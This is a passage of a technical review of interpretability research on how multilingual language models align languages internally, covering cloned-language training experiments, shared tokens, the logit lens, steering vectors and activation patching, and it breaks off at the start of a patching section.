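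In the middle layers of Gemma-2 9B, the average correlation was above 0.5 for every group of language pairs. In Aya Expanse 8B, it passed 0.5 only for pairs of high-resource languages and for pairs from the same region. The best-matched pairs were mostly close relatives, such as Danish and Swedish or Russian and Ukrainian. Cantonese and Mandarin were among the best-matched pairs in all six models, so a low-resource language can still closely match another language if it has a well-resourced relative with a similar script. English and Indonesian, which are unrelated, also ranked near the top in Aya.

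The effects of data scarcity and ancestry are hard to separate here, because 14 of the 18 high-resource languages are Indo-European. Sakajo and colleagues also tested Aranese, a low-resource Romance language with Latin script and grammar close to that of English. Their method joins the tokens of a sentence into a tree based on how close their vectors are, then counts the token insertions and deletions needed to turn one language's tree into another's. In the two multilingual models, German, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian were all close to English, while Aranese, Guarani and Jinghpaw formed a second group further away. Aranese was further from English than Japanese was, even though its grammar is more similar, which suggests that training data matters more than grammar.

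Some of the gap in the tree measure may come from the tokenizer. Sakajo and colleagues divide the edit count by the length of the longer sentence, but if a rare language needs twice as many tokens as English, half of the longer tree must be inserted regardless of its shape. These models also have some competence in Aranese. Qwen3 8B translated it into English with a BLEU score of 19.48, compared with 5.41 for Guarani.

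In NLLB-200, the difference between well-resourced languages and others is gradual, with no obvious sharp break. Mathewson found that 40 well-resourced national languages had an average cosine distance of 0.24 from the other languages, compared with 0.30 for the remaining 95.

Wilie and colleagues have some evidence on whether it matters that a language stays separate from the others. They scored how thoroughly each language mixes with others as 2BR/(B + R), where B is the share of its sentences whose ten nearest neighbours include at least five other languages, and R is the share of all other languages that appear among the neighbours. When they trained Llama-3.1 8B on mathematics problems in English only, mixing fell from about the fourth layer onwards, and the trained model solved 6.4% of the problems in Bengali and 2.4% in Telugu. When they froze the first 12 layers during training, the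 languages stayed mixed, and the model solved 20.4% in Bengali and 16.4% in Telugu. Its English score was also slightly higher, at 46.8% compared with 43.2% without freezing.

They take this as a sign that the alignment itself supports transfer between languages. It may, but freezing 12 layers also preserves everything else those layers do, including how they process Telugu words. The score also measures only whether a sentence's neighbours are in other languages, not whether they are its translations. It uses uncentred vectors, so the additive toy code would score badly.

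## Training models under controlled conditions

The languages in an existing model's training text differ in script, vocabulary, grammar and subject matter all at once, so if French aligns with English better than Thai does, any of these could be the reason. A more direct test of the surface account is to remove one kind of similarity from the training text, train a new model, and check whether the languages still align.

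In 2019, shared tokens were the main suspected cause of a shared code across languages. Pires and colleagues suggested that numbers, web addresses and other word pieces that occur in every language must have one position in the model's space, and that they pull other word pieces into the same region. They also tested how much transfer shared tokens could produce on their own. A BERT trained only on English could transfer name labelling between languages only to the extent that their word pieces overlapped, and its F1 score between different scripts was near zero.

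### Cloning a language

To remove shared tokens altogether, K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, invented a language, "Fake-English". They took English Wikipedia text and shifted the code number of every character by a large constant. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, shifted the tokens instead, which makes the design easier to follow:

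1. Split an English corpus into tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048.
2. Copy the corpus and add 2,048 to every token number, so that token 195 becomes token 2243. Each new token gets its own embedding, which starts from random values.
3. Train one model on both corpora. Nothing in the input marks tokens 195 and 2243 as related.
4. Check whether the nearest neighbour of each English token is its twin, or train the model on a task in English and test it in the clone.

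The clone shares no cognates, letters or numerals with English, so if twin tokens end up with similar vectors, shared spelling can't be the reason. But the clone keeps English grammar and word frequencies, and each word has the same neighbours in cloned form. The model could therefore match "king" with its twin because they are equally common and appear near corresponding words. Since twin tokens always have both the same meaning and the same statistics, researchers can't tell from this design which of the two the model used to align them. Arguably, a model trained only on text can learn meaning only from such statistics. Even so, the statistics of real translations never match as exactly as those of clones.

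Word frequency, the simplest statistic of a text, doesn't align languages on its own. K and colleagues tested this by replacing Spanish, Hindi and Russian text with random words drawn at their natural frequencies. They trained models on this text and Fake-English, then tested them on XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers usually train on English examples and test on translations. The models scored between 34% and 36%, while guessing gives about 33%.

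### Removing vocabulary and script

With real text, Fake-English worked almost as well as English. When K and colleagues used it in place of English, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.9% in Spanish, from 66.4% to 65.7% in Russian and from 60.1% to 59.6% in Hindi.

Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, obtained a similar result with real languages. They marked every token with its language, so that even "Paris" was a different token in English and French. Average XNLI accuracy in French, Russian and Chinese fell by 1.1 points. When they instead added shared tokens by replacing some words with dictionary translations, accuracy in Chinese rose from 68.3% to 72.1%. Shared tokens helped these models transfer between languages but were not necessary for it.

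Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, cloned French, Arabic and Hindi as well as English. They tested each model in the clone after training it on the task in either the original language or the clone. When the clone differed only in script, scores after training in the original language were 1.0 point lower on XNLI and 0.4 points lower on part-of-speech labelling. For a model that had never been trained on clone text, the XNLI gap was 36.7 points. Joint training therefore linked two sets of symbols that had nothing visible in common.

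Good transfer doesn't show that the two languages are interchangeable inside the model. K and colleagues also gave a model one sentence of each XNLI pair in Fake-English and the other in Spanish. It scored 57.9% or 61.1%, depending on the order, compared with 78.5% when both were in Fake-English and 70.9% when both were in Spanish. A model with a strong interlingua, meaning identical vectors for the same meaning, would have lost almost no accuracy on the mixed pairs. A model with a weak interlingua might still have scored poorly, because the task training used only pairs in one language, and a difference in language tags could disrupt the comparison of the two sentences.

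### Sharing layers

Wu and colleagues then gave each language its own copy of some of the model's eight layers. With separate embeddings and separate copies of the first three layers, average XNLI accuracy fell by 7.8 points. With six separate layers, it fell by 29.6 points, and accuracy on Russian and Chinese was close to chance. Shared parameters thus mattered far more than shared tokens. Wu and colleagues suggest that different languages produce similarly shaped representations anyway, and that a model saves capacity by making them overlap.

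They tested the first half of this idea on BERT models trained separately, each on one language. They looked for the rotation W that best maps the vectors X of one model onto the vectors Y that another model gives to the translations:

W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖, with W orthogonal

A rotation learned from 10,000 sentence pairs was surprisingly good at retrieving translations between separately trained monolingual models. A grammatical parser trained on top of the English model also worked on rotated vectors from another model, such as the Chinese one, though mostly less well than with a bilingual model. CKA between the separate models was only slightly lower than within bilingual models, so unconnected networks can score high in practice as well as in theory.

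Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, avoided joint training. They trained a BERT on English, froze all its layers, and learned only new token embeddings for another language, using ordinary text in that language. They then trained the layers on an English task with the English embeddings in place, swapped in the other language's embeddings, and tested the model. It averaged 67.8% on XNLI across 15 languages. Adding separate position embeddings and noise during task training raised this to 70.0%, compared with 71.1% for similar models trained jointly on two languages.

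The layers that handled Chinese here were frozen after training on English alone, so they could not have developed separate Chinese concepts. This level of performance therefore does not require separate concepts for each language. But the result fits the pivot account at least as well as the interlingua account, because the shared code was learned from English.

Models trained jointly may be organised differently. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) reports that the same method works poorly when the frozen model is XLM-R, which is already multilingual. New embeddings trained from random values did much worse than XLM-R's own. The paper attributes this partly to XLM-R encoding different languages, or at least scripts, in different spaces, a structure the new embeddings fail to match.

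### Word order and spare capacity

Dufter and Schütze looked for changes that would break the alignment. Their standard model was tiny, with vectors of 64 numbers, and they trained it on an easy-to-read New Testament of 228,000 words and its clone. They scored alignment from 0 to 1, as the average accuracy of matching words and sentences to their counterparts at two layers.

| Change | Alignment | Perplexity on training text |
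|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 9 |
| Separate special tokens | 0.66 | 9 |
| No random replacement | 0.68 | 9 |
| Separate position embeddings | 0.30 | 9 |
| All three of these | 0.12 | 10 |
| Larger model | 0.58 | 2 |
| Larger model and all three | 0.00 | 1 |
| Different text for each language | 0.25 | 14 |
| Clone with reversed word order | 0.01 | 11 |

Special tokens mark things like the start of a text or a masked word. Random replacement is a step in BERT's training that swaps some words for random ones, which can come from the other language. Position embeddings encode where a token stands in the sentence. BERT uses the same ones for both languages, so the first word in English and the first word in the clone share a position embedding.

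Judged by perplexity, the model with the reversed clone predicted its training text about as well as the original model, yet its languages hardly aligned. A model can therefore learn two languages well without putting them into a common code. Whether it forms a common code depends partly on its spare capacity, since the larger model kept the languages apart once it had lost the three cues. Alignment also appeared late in training, when predictions had nearly stopped improving. These results come from a very small corpus, but a larger test with real languages supported the finding about word order. When Dufter and Schütze reversed the German text for a model of English, German and Hindi, XNLI accuracy fell from 57% to 41% in German and hardly changed in Hindi.

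Reversing English sentences exaggerates the effect of word-order differences between real languages, because no natural language has the exact reverse of English word order. Deshpande and colleagues also rearranged sentences to follow the grammar of another language, for example by moving the verb to the end. With the vocabulary unchanged, this lowered the XNLI score by 0.9 points, compared with 10.2 for reversal.

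Deshpande and colleagues then combined changes, and the results explain some of the earlier disagreement. For English, a new script or a reversed word order alone lowered XNLI scores by 2 or 3 points, but both together lowered them by 19, so a model can apparently use one cue when the other is missing. K and colleagues could remove shared tokens with almost no loss because their languages still had enough other structure in common. Their result doesn't show that shared tokens never matter. When Deshpande and colleagues combined a new script with the milder, realistic reordering, XNLI scores fell only about 3 points more than with reordering alone.

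Across these variants, transfer rose with how often a token's nearest neighbour was its twin, with a rank correlation of 0.94 on XNLI. The cues may well help by aligning the embeddings, although a correlation can't establish that.

### Shared tokens in GPT-style models

All of the models above are encoders, and the main evidence that shared tokens matter more than those results suggest comes from decoders. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 bilingual decoders with 85 million parameters each, four for each of six languages paired with English. They used the cloning trick on real text. In each setting, they chose which of the tokens common to both languages would stay shared, and gave every other token of the second language a new number. They ranked the common tokens by how similar each one's XLM-R vectors were in the two languages, and treated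 the top half as similar in meaning and the bottom half as dissimilar. "Actor" means the same in English and Spanish, while "pie" is Spanish for "foot".

XNLI accuracy (%) in the second language, after training on English examples, was:

| Paired with English | All tokens shared | Only similar ones | Only dissimilar ones | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
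| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without shared tokens, transfer nearly disappeared, even to Spanish, while accuracy in English stayed about the same. This supports the surface account far more than any of the 2019 results do. Sharing only tokens with different meanings still helped, and for Spanish it worked as well as sharing the full set. However, these tokens were the half ranked least similar in meaning, so they were dissimilar only relative to the other half and were not necessarily false friends.

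For the four languages more distant from English, when only tokens with different meanings were shared, their vectors in the middle layer ended up closer across languages than those of tokens with the same meaning. Some of this is automatic, because a shared token starts from the same embedding in both languages. But a researcher who measured similarity in such a model would find matches unrelated to meaning. When the languages shared no tokens, words with similar meanings were still somewhat closer than words with different meanings, so a weak alignment by meaning remained.

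Experiments with cloned languages give similar results for decoders. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned each English text to either English or its clone, so the two languages had the same statistics but no parallel text. With equal amounts of each, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of each token and its copy was 0.02. The model reached a perplexity of 26.1, slightly worse than the 25.3 of a model trained on half the data in one language. Identical grammar and word frequencies were therefore not enough to align the languages here.

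Alignment improved when one language dominated. With nine tenths of the text in English and one tenth in the clone, the cosine rose to 0.28. Perplexity in the clone was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on that tenth alone. The order of the text also mattered. When English dominated the first half of training and the clone the second, the clone's perplexity fell to 24.4, although the total amounts were equal and performance in English was only slightly worse. A plausible explanation is that the model first learns to process one language and then fits the other into what it has learned, which would bias the common code towards the dominant language. However, Schäfer and colleagues could not establish that imbalance has this effect between real languages.

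It is still unclear why small decoders need shared tokens so much more than encoders do. Random replacement gives encoders some mixed-language contexts that decoders lack, but Dufter and Schütze found that removing random replacement alone made little difference. Balanced training text may be part of the reason. Training encoders and decoders on the same text, with the same proportions of each language, would help settle this.

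### What typological distance still explains

Even without shared tokens, some languages align better with English than others. K and colleagues trained on a gigabyte of text each in Fake-English, which shares no characters with Spanish or Russian, and in those two languages, but accuracy was 5.2 points higher in Spanish than in Russian. They attribute the gap to structure, meaning everything about a language that doesn't depend on its script. More distant languages also depend more on shared layers. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, using separate embeddings and three separate layers lowered scores by 4.4 points in French and 11.9 in Chinese.

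Script is a poor guide to this distance. Turkish uses the Latin alphabet, as English does, but in Kallini and colleagues' models with all tokens shared, it scored 14 points below Chinese. Word order may be part of the reason, since Turkish usually puts the verb last, while Chinese and English put it in the middle. But the reordering experiments suggest that word order accounts for only a few points on XNLI, though it matters more for labelling names, where realistic reordering lowered scores by 14.6 points. The rest of the gap could come from word endings, differences in how languages divide up meaning, or how the tokenizer splits words. Typological distance predicts alignment partly because it combines all of these, and the experiments have isolated only word order.

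### Removing translations and mixed-language text

Web text happens to contain many translations and pages that mix languages. A model could learn the correspondences between languages directly from these, without any pressure towards a common code.

Experiments with cloned languages suggest that parallel text helps. Dufter and Schütze's alignment score fell from 0.70 to 0.25 when English and its clone came from different halves of the New Testament, but each language also had half as much text. Deshpande and colleagues obtained the best transfer with parallel corpora, and the worst when the first language's text came from Wikipedia and the second's from general web pages. For real languages, however, *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) varied the share of translated sentences in pretraining and found only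 a minimal effect on alignment. More translations may have sped up the sharing of representations early in training and left fewer neurons specific to one language, but alignment reached similar levels without translations.

Translation, however, depends heavily on parallel documents. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing all bilingual documents cut the average BLEU score from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the parallel documents restored it to 20.2, while putting back only text that switches between languages, which is far more common, raised it to 12.4. English-to-German scores fell partly because the model answered in German less than half the time without parallel documents. When it did write German, its translations were also worse. A model can thus have aligned representations and still translate poorly, so poor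 translation is weak evidence against a common code.

The results for mixed-language text are harder to reconcile. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports that replacing all documents that switch languages lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's alignment score on parallel sentences from 0.66 to 0.43. Perplexity also rose from 40.5 to 66.0, so the model had become worse overall, and the drop in alignment may be part of that general decline.

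Adding text that mixes languages does seem to help models align them. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, used a language model to insert switches between English, Dutch and Chinese into a corpus of 100 million words. Small decoders trained on it aligned parallel text better, particularly across scripts, and the gain persisted through later training on text in one language at a time. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) found a weaker effect on sentences for English and Chinese. For English and Dutch, the gain was largest for words whose spellings differ, which suggests that shared contexts can partly substitute for shared spelling. "Answer" and "antwoord" aligned better with mixed text, while the similarly spelled "material" and "materiaal" aligned well with or without it.

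### From copying to translation

These experiments show what helps alignment form, but the trained model may no longer depend on the same cues. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, tracked this change in a 1.7-billion-parameter decoder. They trained it on nine languages, with half of the text in English and no deliberately added translations, and saved 200 checkpoints, one every 185 million tokens. At each checkpoint, they gave the model five examples of translated words and asked it to translate a sixth, for all 72 ordered pairs of languages.

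The model learned to copy before it learned to translate. After about 9.5 billion training tokens, it could repeat a word in the same language 94% of the time. When asked for a translation, it often copied the source word or one of the examples, and these errors peaked at more than half of its answers. Sometimes it copied only part of the source word. When asked for the French for "irrtümlich" (German for "mistaken"), it kept the "irr" and produced "irréparable". It learned to translate word pairs that share tokens first, and began to correctly translate pairs that share none after about 11 billion training tokens. Training ended before the model converged, with average accuracy at 32.1%.

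Körner and colleagues then identified parameters in the first three layers that promote copying, and halved them. The final model copied source words less, while its translation accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points, mostly on words for which copying gives the right answer. So although common tokens provide the model's first correct translations, most of its later translations don't depend on this copying mechanism. The surface account describes the early model fairly well but is not enough for the later one. (The example words always differed between languages, which may itself have discouraged copying.)

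To find out how early in training the middle layers became usable, the researchers replaced layers 10 to 15 of the final model with the same layers from earlier checkpoints. With layers from the checkpoint at 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, this hybrid reached 90% of the final accuracy, well before the unmodified model did. An earlier study of EuroLLM checkpoints likewise found that shared representations appeared before the model could use them to translate.

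In the first half of training, combining early top layers with final bottom and middle layers worked about as well as the middle-layer swap, so the bottom layers probably limited the model's performance. The swap also does not distinguish an interlingua from a pivot, because middle layers that worked in English could have matured just as early in a model that got half of its text in English.

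## Whether the middle layers work in English

The pivot account predicts that a model translating French into Chinese will represent an English word partway through. Researchers usually check this with the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. The lens feeds a vector from a middle layer directly to the output layer, producing a list of the words the model would predict if it stopped there.

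### Decoding a translation layer by layer

Let h_j be the residual stream vector after layer j at the last token of the prompt, and let u_t be the output layer's vector for token t. The lens gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax:

score_j(t) = u_t · norm(h_j)

P_j(t) = exp(score_j(t)) / Σ_s exp(score_j(s))

The function norm rescales the vector, as the model does before its output layer. At the last layer, P_j is the model's real prediction. At earlier layers, it is the result of applying the output layer to a vector that layer was not trained to decode.

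Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama 2, a family of models from Meta whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" (flower) and an opening quotation mark where the fifth translation should go. The correct answer is the single token 花. The lens reads the vector at that quotation mark. In the largest version of the model, which has 80 layers, such prompts typically go through three stages:

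1. In layers 1 to 40, the lens returns close to nothing. The probabilities have an entropy of about 14 bits, and spreading them evenly over all 32,000 tokens would give about 15.
2. In layers 41 to 70, the entropy drops to 1 or 2 bits, equivalent to a choice between two and four equally likely tokens. The English word, "flower", is ahead of 花.
3. In layers 71 to 80, 花 overtakes "flower" and becomes the answer.

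The French word has practically no probability at any layer.

Wendler and colleagues used 139 Chinese, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, and dropped any that began with the same token as their English translation. Besides translation, they had the models repeat a word in one language and fill in a missing word in a sentence. English came first in nearly every combination of task, language and model size, and also in Mistral-7B, a model from another company.

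The exception was the repetition of Chinese words, where Chinese rose alongside English. Wendler and colleagues suspect the tokenizer is the cause, because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. Their Estonian test counts against this explanation, because Estonian also passed English in the middle layers when the smallest model repeated Estonian words, even though only one of the 99 words was a single token.

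### How a neutral code can look English

Wendler and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 works with concepts, which are "biased toward English", and that English is a pivot for meaning rather than for wording. They stop short of concluding that the model translates into English and then out again.

Their explanation depends on the output vectors. Suppose a middle-layer vector has one number for the concept of a flower, one that marks English and one that marks Chinese. Let the output vector for "flower" be (1, 0.5, 0) and the one for 花 be (0.5, 0, 1). The English word has the stronger concept component, which is plausible for a model that has seen it far more often. Now compare a state that contains only the concept with one that also marks it as English:

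| Middle state | Vector | Score for "flower" | Score for 花 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral concept | (6, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 |
| English word | (3, 3, 0) | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The gap is 3 in both cases, so if these were the only two words in the vocabulary, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 95% in both. But the first state contains no English. If a later layer adds 6 to its Chinese marker, the score for 花 rises to 9 and the model outputs 花 without having translated it from English.

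The lens can return only words from the vocabulary, so a language-neutral code will always appear as some language, most likely the dominant one. English words in the lens's output therefore can't distinguish a strict pivot through English from an interlingua that lies closer to English than to other languages.

The lens also misses whatever doesn't affect the word scores. To estimate how much it misses, Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the middle states align with output vectors in general, relative to how closely output vectors align with one another. This ratio stayed at about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as the lens's predictions switched to Chinese. So most of a middle state lies in directions that hardly contribute to predicting the next word. These directions could hold the context, the target language, or a concept code unlike any language's words.

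A more elaborate tool, the tuned lens, learns a separate correction for each layer. It wouldn't help here because it learns to reproduce the model's final prediction, so it would tend to turn "flower" into 花 and hide any sign of English in the middle layers.

### Content words and steering

Wendler and colleagues tested single words in rigid prompts. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, let four newer models write freely in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the decoded layers. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama 3.1 70B and Aya-23, a model trained on 23 languages, prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did. For example, when Llama wrote in French about a boat on a calm lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French nouns, but no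 English for "du" or "le".

Mandarin gives the cleanest figures, because some Dutch words, such as "water", are spelled the same in English and the lens can't be used to distinguish the two. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya. A model that always worked through English words should come much closer to 100%, although the method may miss some cases, since an English synonym could appear instead and many Mandarin particles have no English equivalent. The ranking roughly follows how much of the training was in other languages, but that doesn't explain why Mixtral is so far above Llama.

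Schut and colleagues also changed the models' states, which gets round some of the lens's limits. They computed a steering vector for a topic by subtracting one representation from another, for example

v = h(love) − h(hate)

and added a multiple of v to the model's states while it wrote. Steering counted as a success if the text contained the target word and remained coherent. They used 72 target words, with sentences in all five languages. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language in which the model was writing. They argue that a universal code would have made all languages work about equally well.

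This is better evidence against separate copies than for an English pivot. If French had its own concept directions, an English vector should have little effect on a French sentence, let alone outperform a French vector. The advantage of English has other possible explanations. In Llama, the English target words averaged 1.39 tokens and the French, German and Dutch ones just over 2, and a concept is probably harder to capture in one vector when its word is split into pieces. The model also presumably represents English sentences more accurately, so an English vector may be a less noisy estimate of the same shared direction. Moreover, in activation patching, concepts taken from English prompts do no better than those taken from other languages.

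Their last experiment mixed the states for "the capital of Canada is" in two languages. If each state is the sum of a fact and a language, then

α h_Dutch + (1 − α) h_English = z(Ottawa) + α z(Dutch) + (1 − α) z(English)

and the fact should survive any mixture. It did: accuracy moved smoothly between the levels of the two languages, and the models tended to answer in English. But separate copies could produce this too, because a mixture would then contain a weakened English "Ottawa" and a weakened Dutch one, and both lead to the right city. The preference for English answers shows a bias in the choice of output language, which is a different matter from the language of the concept.

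### Models with a different dominant language

If the logit lens decodes the middle layers into English words because English dominates training, changing the dominant language should change the decoded words. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They propose that a model maps different kinds of input, including languages, computer code and images, into one shared space, where inputs with the same meaning lie close together. They call this space the semantic hub, after a theory about the human brain. They also propose that the dominant language "scaffolds" the hub, meaning that the logit lens can partly decode it into that language's words.

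They tested the first part by comparing 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations and with unrelated Chinese sentences. The translations were more similar to the English sentences, most clearly in the middle layers, in all four models: Llama 2, Llama 3, the mainly Chinese Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, which has no dominant language. They tested the second part by giving Llama 3 the openings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the lens gave the English translation of the next token a higher probability than the Chinese token itself, so the pattern also occurs in ordinary text.

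When Baichuan-2 processed English text, its middle layers decoded mostly to Chinese, and English took over only at the end. English therefore has no special status, which fits the pivot account but also fits a shared code that leans towards the most frequent language. BLOOM is harder to explain with the pivot account. Under the lens, its middle layers decoded mostly to symbols with no clear meaning, and no language led, yet translations were still closer together than unrelated sentences. A model trained without any English also develops features that several languages share. So a model can bring translations together without a visible pivot, although the lens may work badly on BLOOM, as other researchers have found.

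Wu and colleagues found that English words also appeared inside Llama 3 when it completed sums written in numerals. Until around layer 25, the English word for the missing number was about as probable as the numeral. The model could be translating the sums into English, but it seems more likely that number words and numerals both lie close to the same concept of a quantity.

Japanese provides a finer comparison, because Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, could study three models of the same size, 13 billion parameters, with known training text:

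| Model | Training text | Middle layers when the answer is Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 90% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2, then 100 billion more tokens, 90% Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Mainly Japanese |

Swallow's additional training used only a twentieth as many tokens as Llama 2's original two trillion, but it changed the lens readings. Some of the change may come from the vocabulary, which grew from 32,000 to 43,176 tokens. With the new Japanese tokens, the lens can return more Japanese words even if the middle layers stay the same.

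Zhong and colleagues also tested French and Chinese, which neither Japanese model had as a main training language. In LLM-jp, the middle layers leaned towards Japanese when the answer was Chinese and English when it was French. Swallow used both, usually English more than Japanese. These results fit poorly with a strict pivot language, which should stay the same whatever the target. They fit a shared code that already carries some information about the target language, since information marking the target as Chinese probably lies closer to Japanese words than to English ones. Spelling may also contribute. Zhong and colleagues chose word pairs that differ between Chinese and Japanese, but the two words in their example for "principle", 原则 and 原則, share their first character.

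They also asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the month in which the Japanese school year starts. The middle layers tended to produce answers that fit the culture of the latent language, and later layers corrected them. If this held up on a larger set of questions, it would mean the bias affects content as well as word choice. But an English-heavy model has been trained on more text about schools in English-speaking countries, so all of the accounts predict that it would start with their school calendar.

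The language a model writes in is not a reliable guide to the language its middle layers favour. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compares two models, Swallow and CAT-Thinking, on science, mathematics and programming problems. At the last layer, CAT-Thinking almost always favoured Japanese tokens and Swallow hardly ever did, but in the early and middle layers Swallow often had the stronger preference for Japanese.

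### Looking for a dominant language without the vocabulary

Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, measured each language's dominance without using the output layer. They ran 100 parallel sentences in each of nine languages through two small models, mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and BLOOM (1.7 billion). At each layer, they fitted a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and spread, to each language's token vectors. They could then calculate the probability P(T | h) that any vector h belongs to the cloud of language T. The dominance of T is the average of that probability over the tokens of all the other languages. If the models processed French and Hindi through English, many French and Hindi tokens should fall in the English cloud, and English should score high.

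English did not stand out in the middle layers, where it scored about 0.1, like most languages. Scores in the other layers were near zero. Hindi scored highest, reaching 0.20 in mGPT, and Shani and Basirat suspect that punctuation or tokenization is responsible. The tokens that fell most clearly into another language's cloud were largely punctuation and names. Between English and French, the nouns among them were mainly cognates and loanwords such as "club", so surface features explain these cases well.

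Nine languages whose token representations overlapped completely would each score one ninth, or 0.11, so a score of 0.1 is close to what complete overlap would produce. Shani and Basirat instead take it to mean that each language dominates about 10% of other languages' tokens. For mGPT's eighth layer, their published scores imply that a token's own language received an average probability of only about 0.16. The low scores are a sign of heavy overlap with no dominant language, which supports their broader conclusion that languages share a space in the middle layers.

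This is compatible with the results for Llama 2. English made up about 30% of BLOOM's training text, compared with 90% of Llama 2's, so there is less reason to expect BLOOM to pivot through English. Also, the lens measures which word a state predicts next, whereas the Gaussians locate the whole state, including any marker of the input language. A state could keep its French marker and still contain the English word "flower".

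In a 2025 workshop paper, *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Basirat reached a rather different conclusion about the same two models. The paper borrows three terms from research on bilingual people. A *coordinate* learner keeps a separate system for each language, as in the separate-subspace account. A *sub-coordinate* learner understands other languages by translating them into a dominant one, as in the pivot account. A *compound* learner has one set of concepts with several sets of words, as in the interlingua account. Basirat finds that mGPT and BLOOM are mainly coordinate, that the encoders multilingual BERT and XLM-R mix coordinate and compound learning, and that there is little sign of sub-coordinate learning in any of them.

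The evidence for coordinate learning is a measure of how much a classifier can learn about a label Y, such as the language, from a vector X:

usable information = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y | nothing)

The measure is 0 if the vector doesn't reduce H, the classifier's remaining uncertainty about the label, and 1 if it reduces H to zero. In the two decoders, usable information about the language rose through the layers. But a weak interlingua would pass both this test and Martins and Dunn's. Basirat also had the classifier predict language and part of speech together, but a vector that contains a shared noun direction and a French marker lets the classifier predict both labels.

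The evidence against sub-coordinate learning is a little more useful. Basirat used KL divergence, a statistical distance, to measure how far each language's distribution of vectors lay from the English one. In the decoders, the distance was greatest in the middle layers, where a pivot should have made it smallest. Only mGPT's vectors moved sharply towards English, and they did so in the top layers. Basirat didn't subtract each language's mean vector, so large differences that mark the language could still be hiding a concept code that leans towards English.

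### Damaging English to test French and Chinese

A more decisive test would remove the English-specific part of the middle layers and have the model translate from French into Chinese, with no English in the prompt. In the small example above, setting the English marker to 0 changes the English word but leaves the neutral concept unchanged. If French-to-Chinese translation got worse by about as much as translation into English, the model would depend on English. If the model could no longer write English but still translated French into Chinese, that would rule out a strict pivot. Removing the English-specific part would leave intact a shared code that only divides up meaning much as English does, so this looser version of the pivot account needs other evidence.

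The removed directions have to be specific to English. If researchers removed every direction that raises the score of "flower", they would also remove the shared concept, and a failure would be expected whether or not the middle layers work in English. Removing German directions of similar size would provide a control.

No published study seems to have done exactly this, though several have come close. *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2021) erased half of the neurons reserved for one language pair in a translation model. Translations for that pair became much worse, and those for other pairs only slightly worse. Erasing a fifth of the general neurons lowered every pair's score by 15 to 20 BLEU points. But the training method had assigned the neurons to these roles, so a model trained without such assignments might be organised differently.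 *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) removed a direction that promotes translation in three small models. The models then ranked the correct word lower, and the damage was largely limited to translation, but the direction represents the task of translating rather than English.

The most relevant results come from *Translation Heads* (2026), which distinguishes attention heads that carry a sentence's meaning from heads that carry the target language. When either kind was disabled, Gemma 3 12B still wrote English when translating into English, although disabling the meaning heads severely damaged the translations. English therefore seems to be the model's default output, which the language heads must override for other languages. That would help explain why English so often comes first under the lens. In a smaller Gemma model, vectors from the top meaning head decoded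 to words in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Korean, Russian and Vietnamese. But all 20 translation directions in the Gemma 3 12B experiment had English on one side, so the experiment couldn't show whether French-to-Chinese translation depends on English.

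## Moving a concept from one prompt to another

The logit lens shows which words a middle layer would predict, but not whether later layers use them. Activation patching tests this directly. Researchers copy part of a model's internal state from one run into another and observe how the output changes.

The method needs two prompts. While the model processes the source prompt, the researchers store its residual stream vector at one position and layer. They then run the target prompt and overwrite the vector at the matching place:

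h_target(n, j) ← h_source(m, j)

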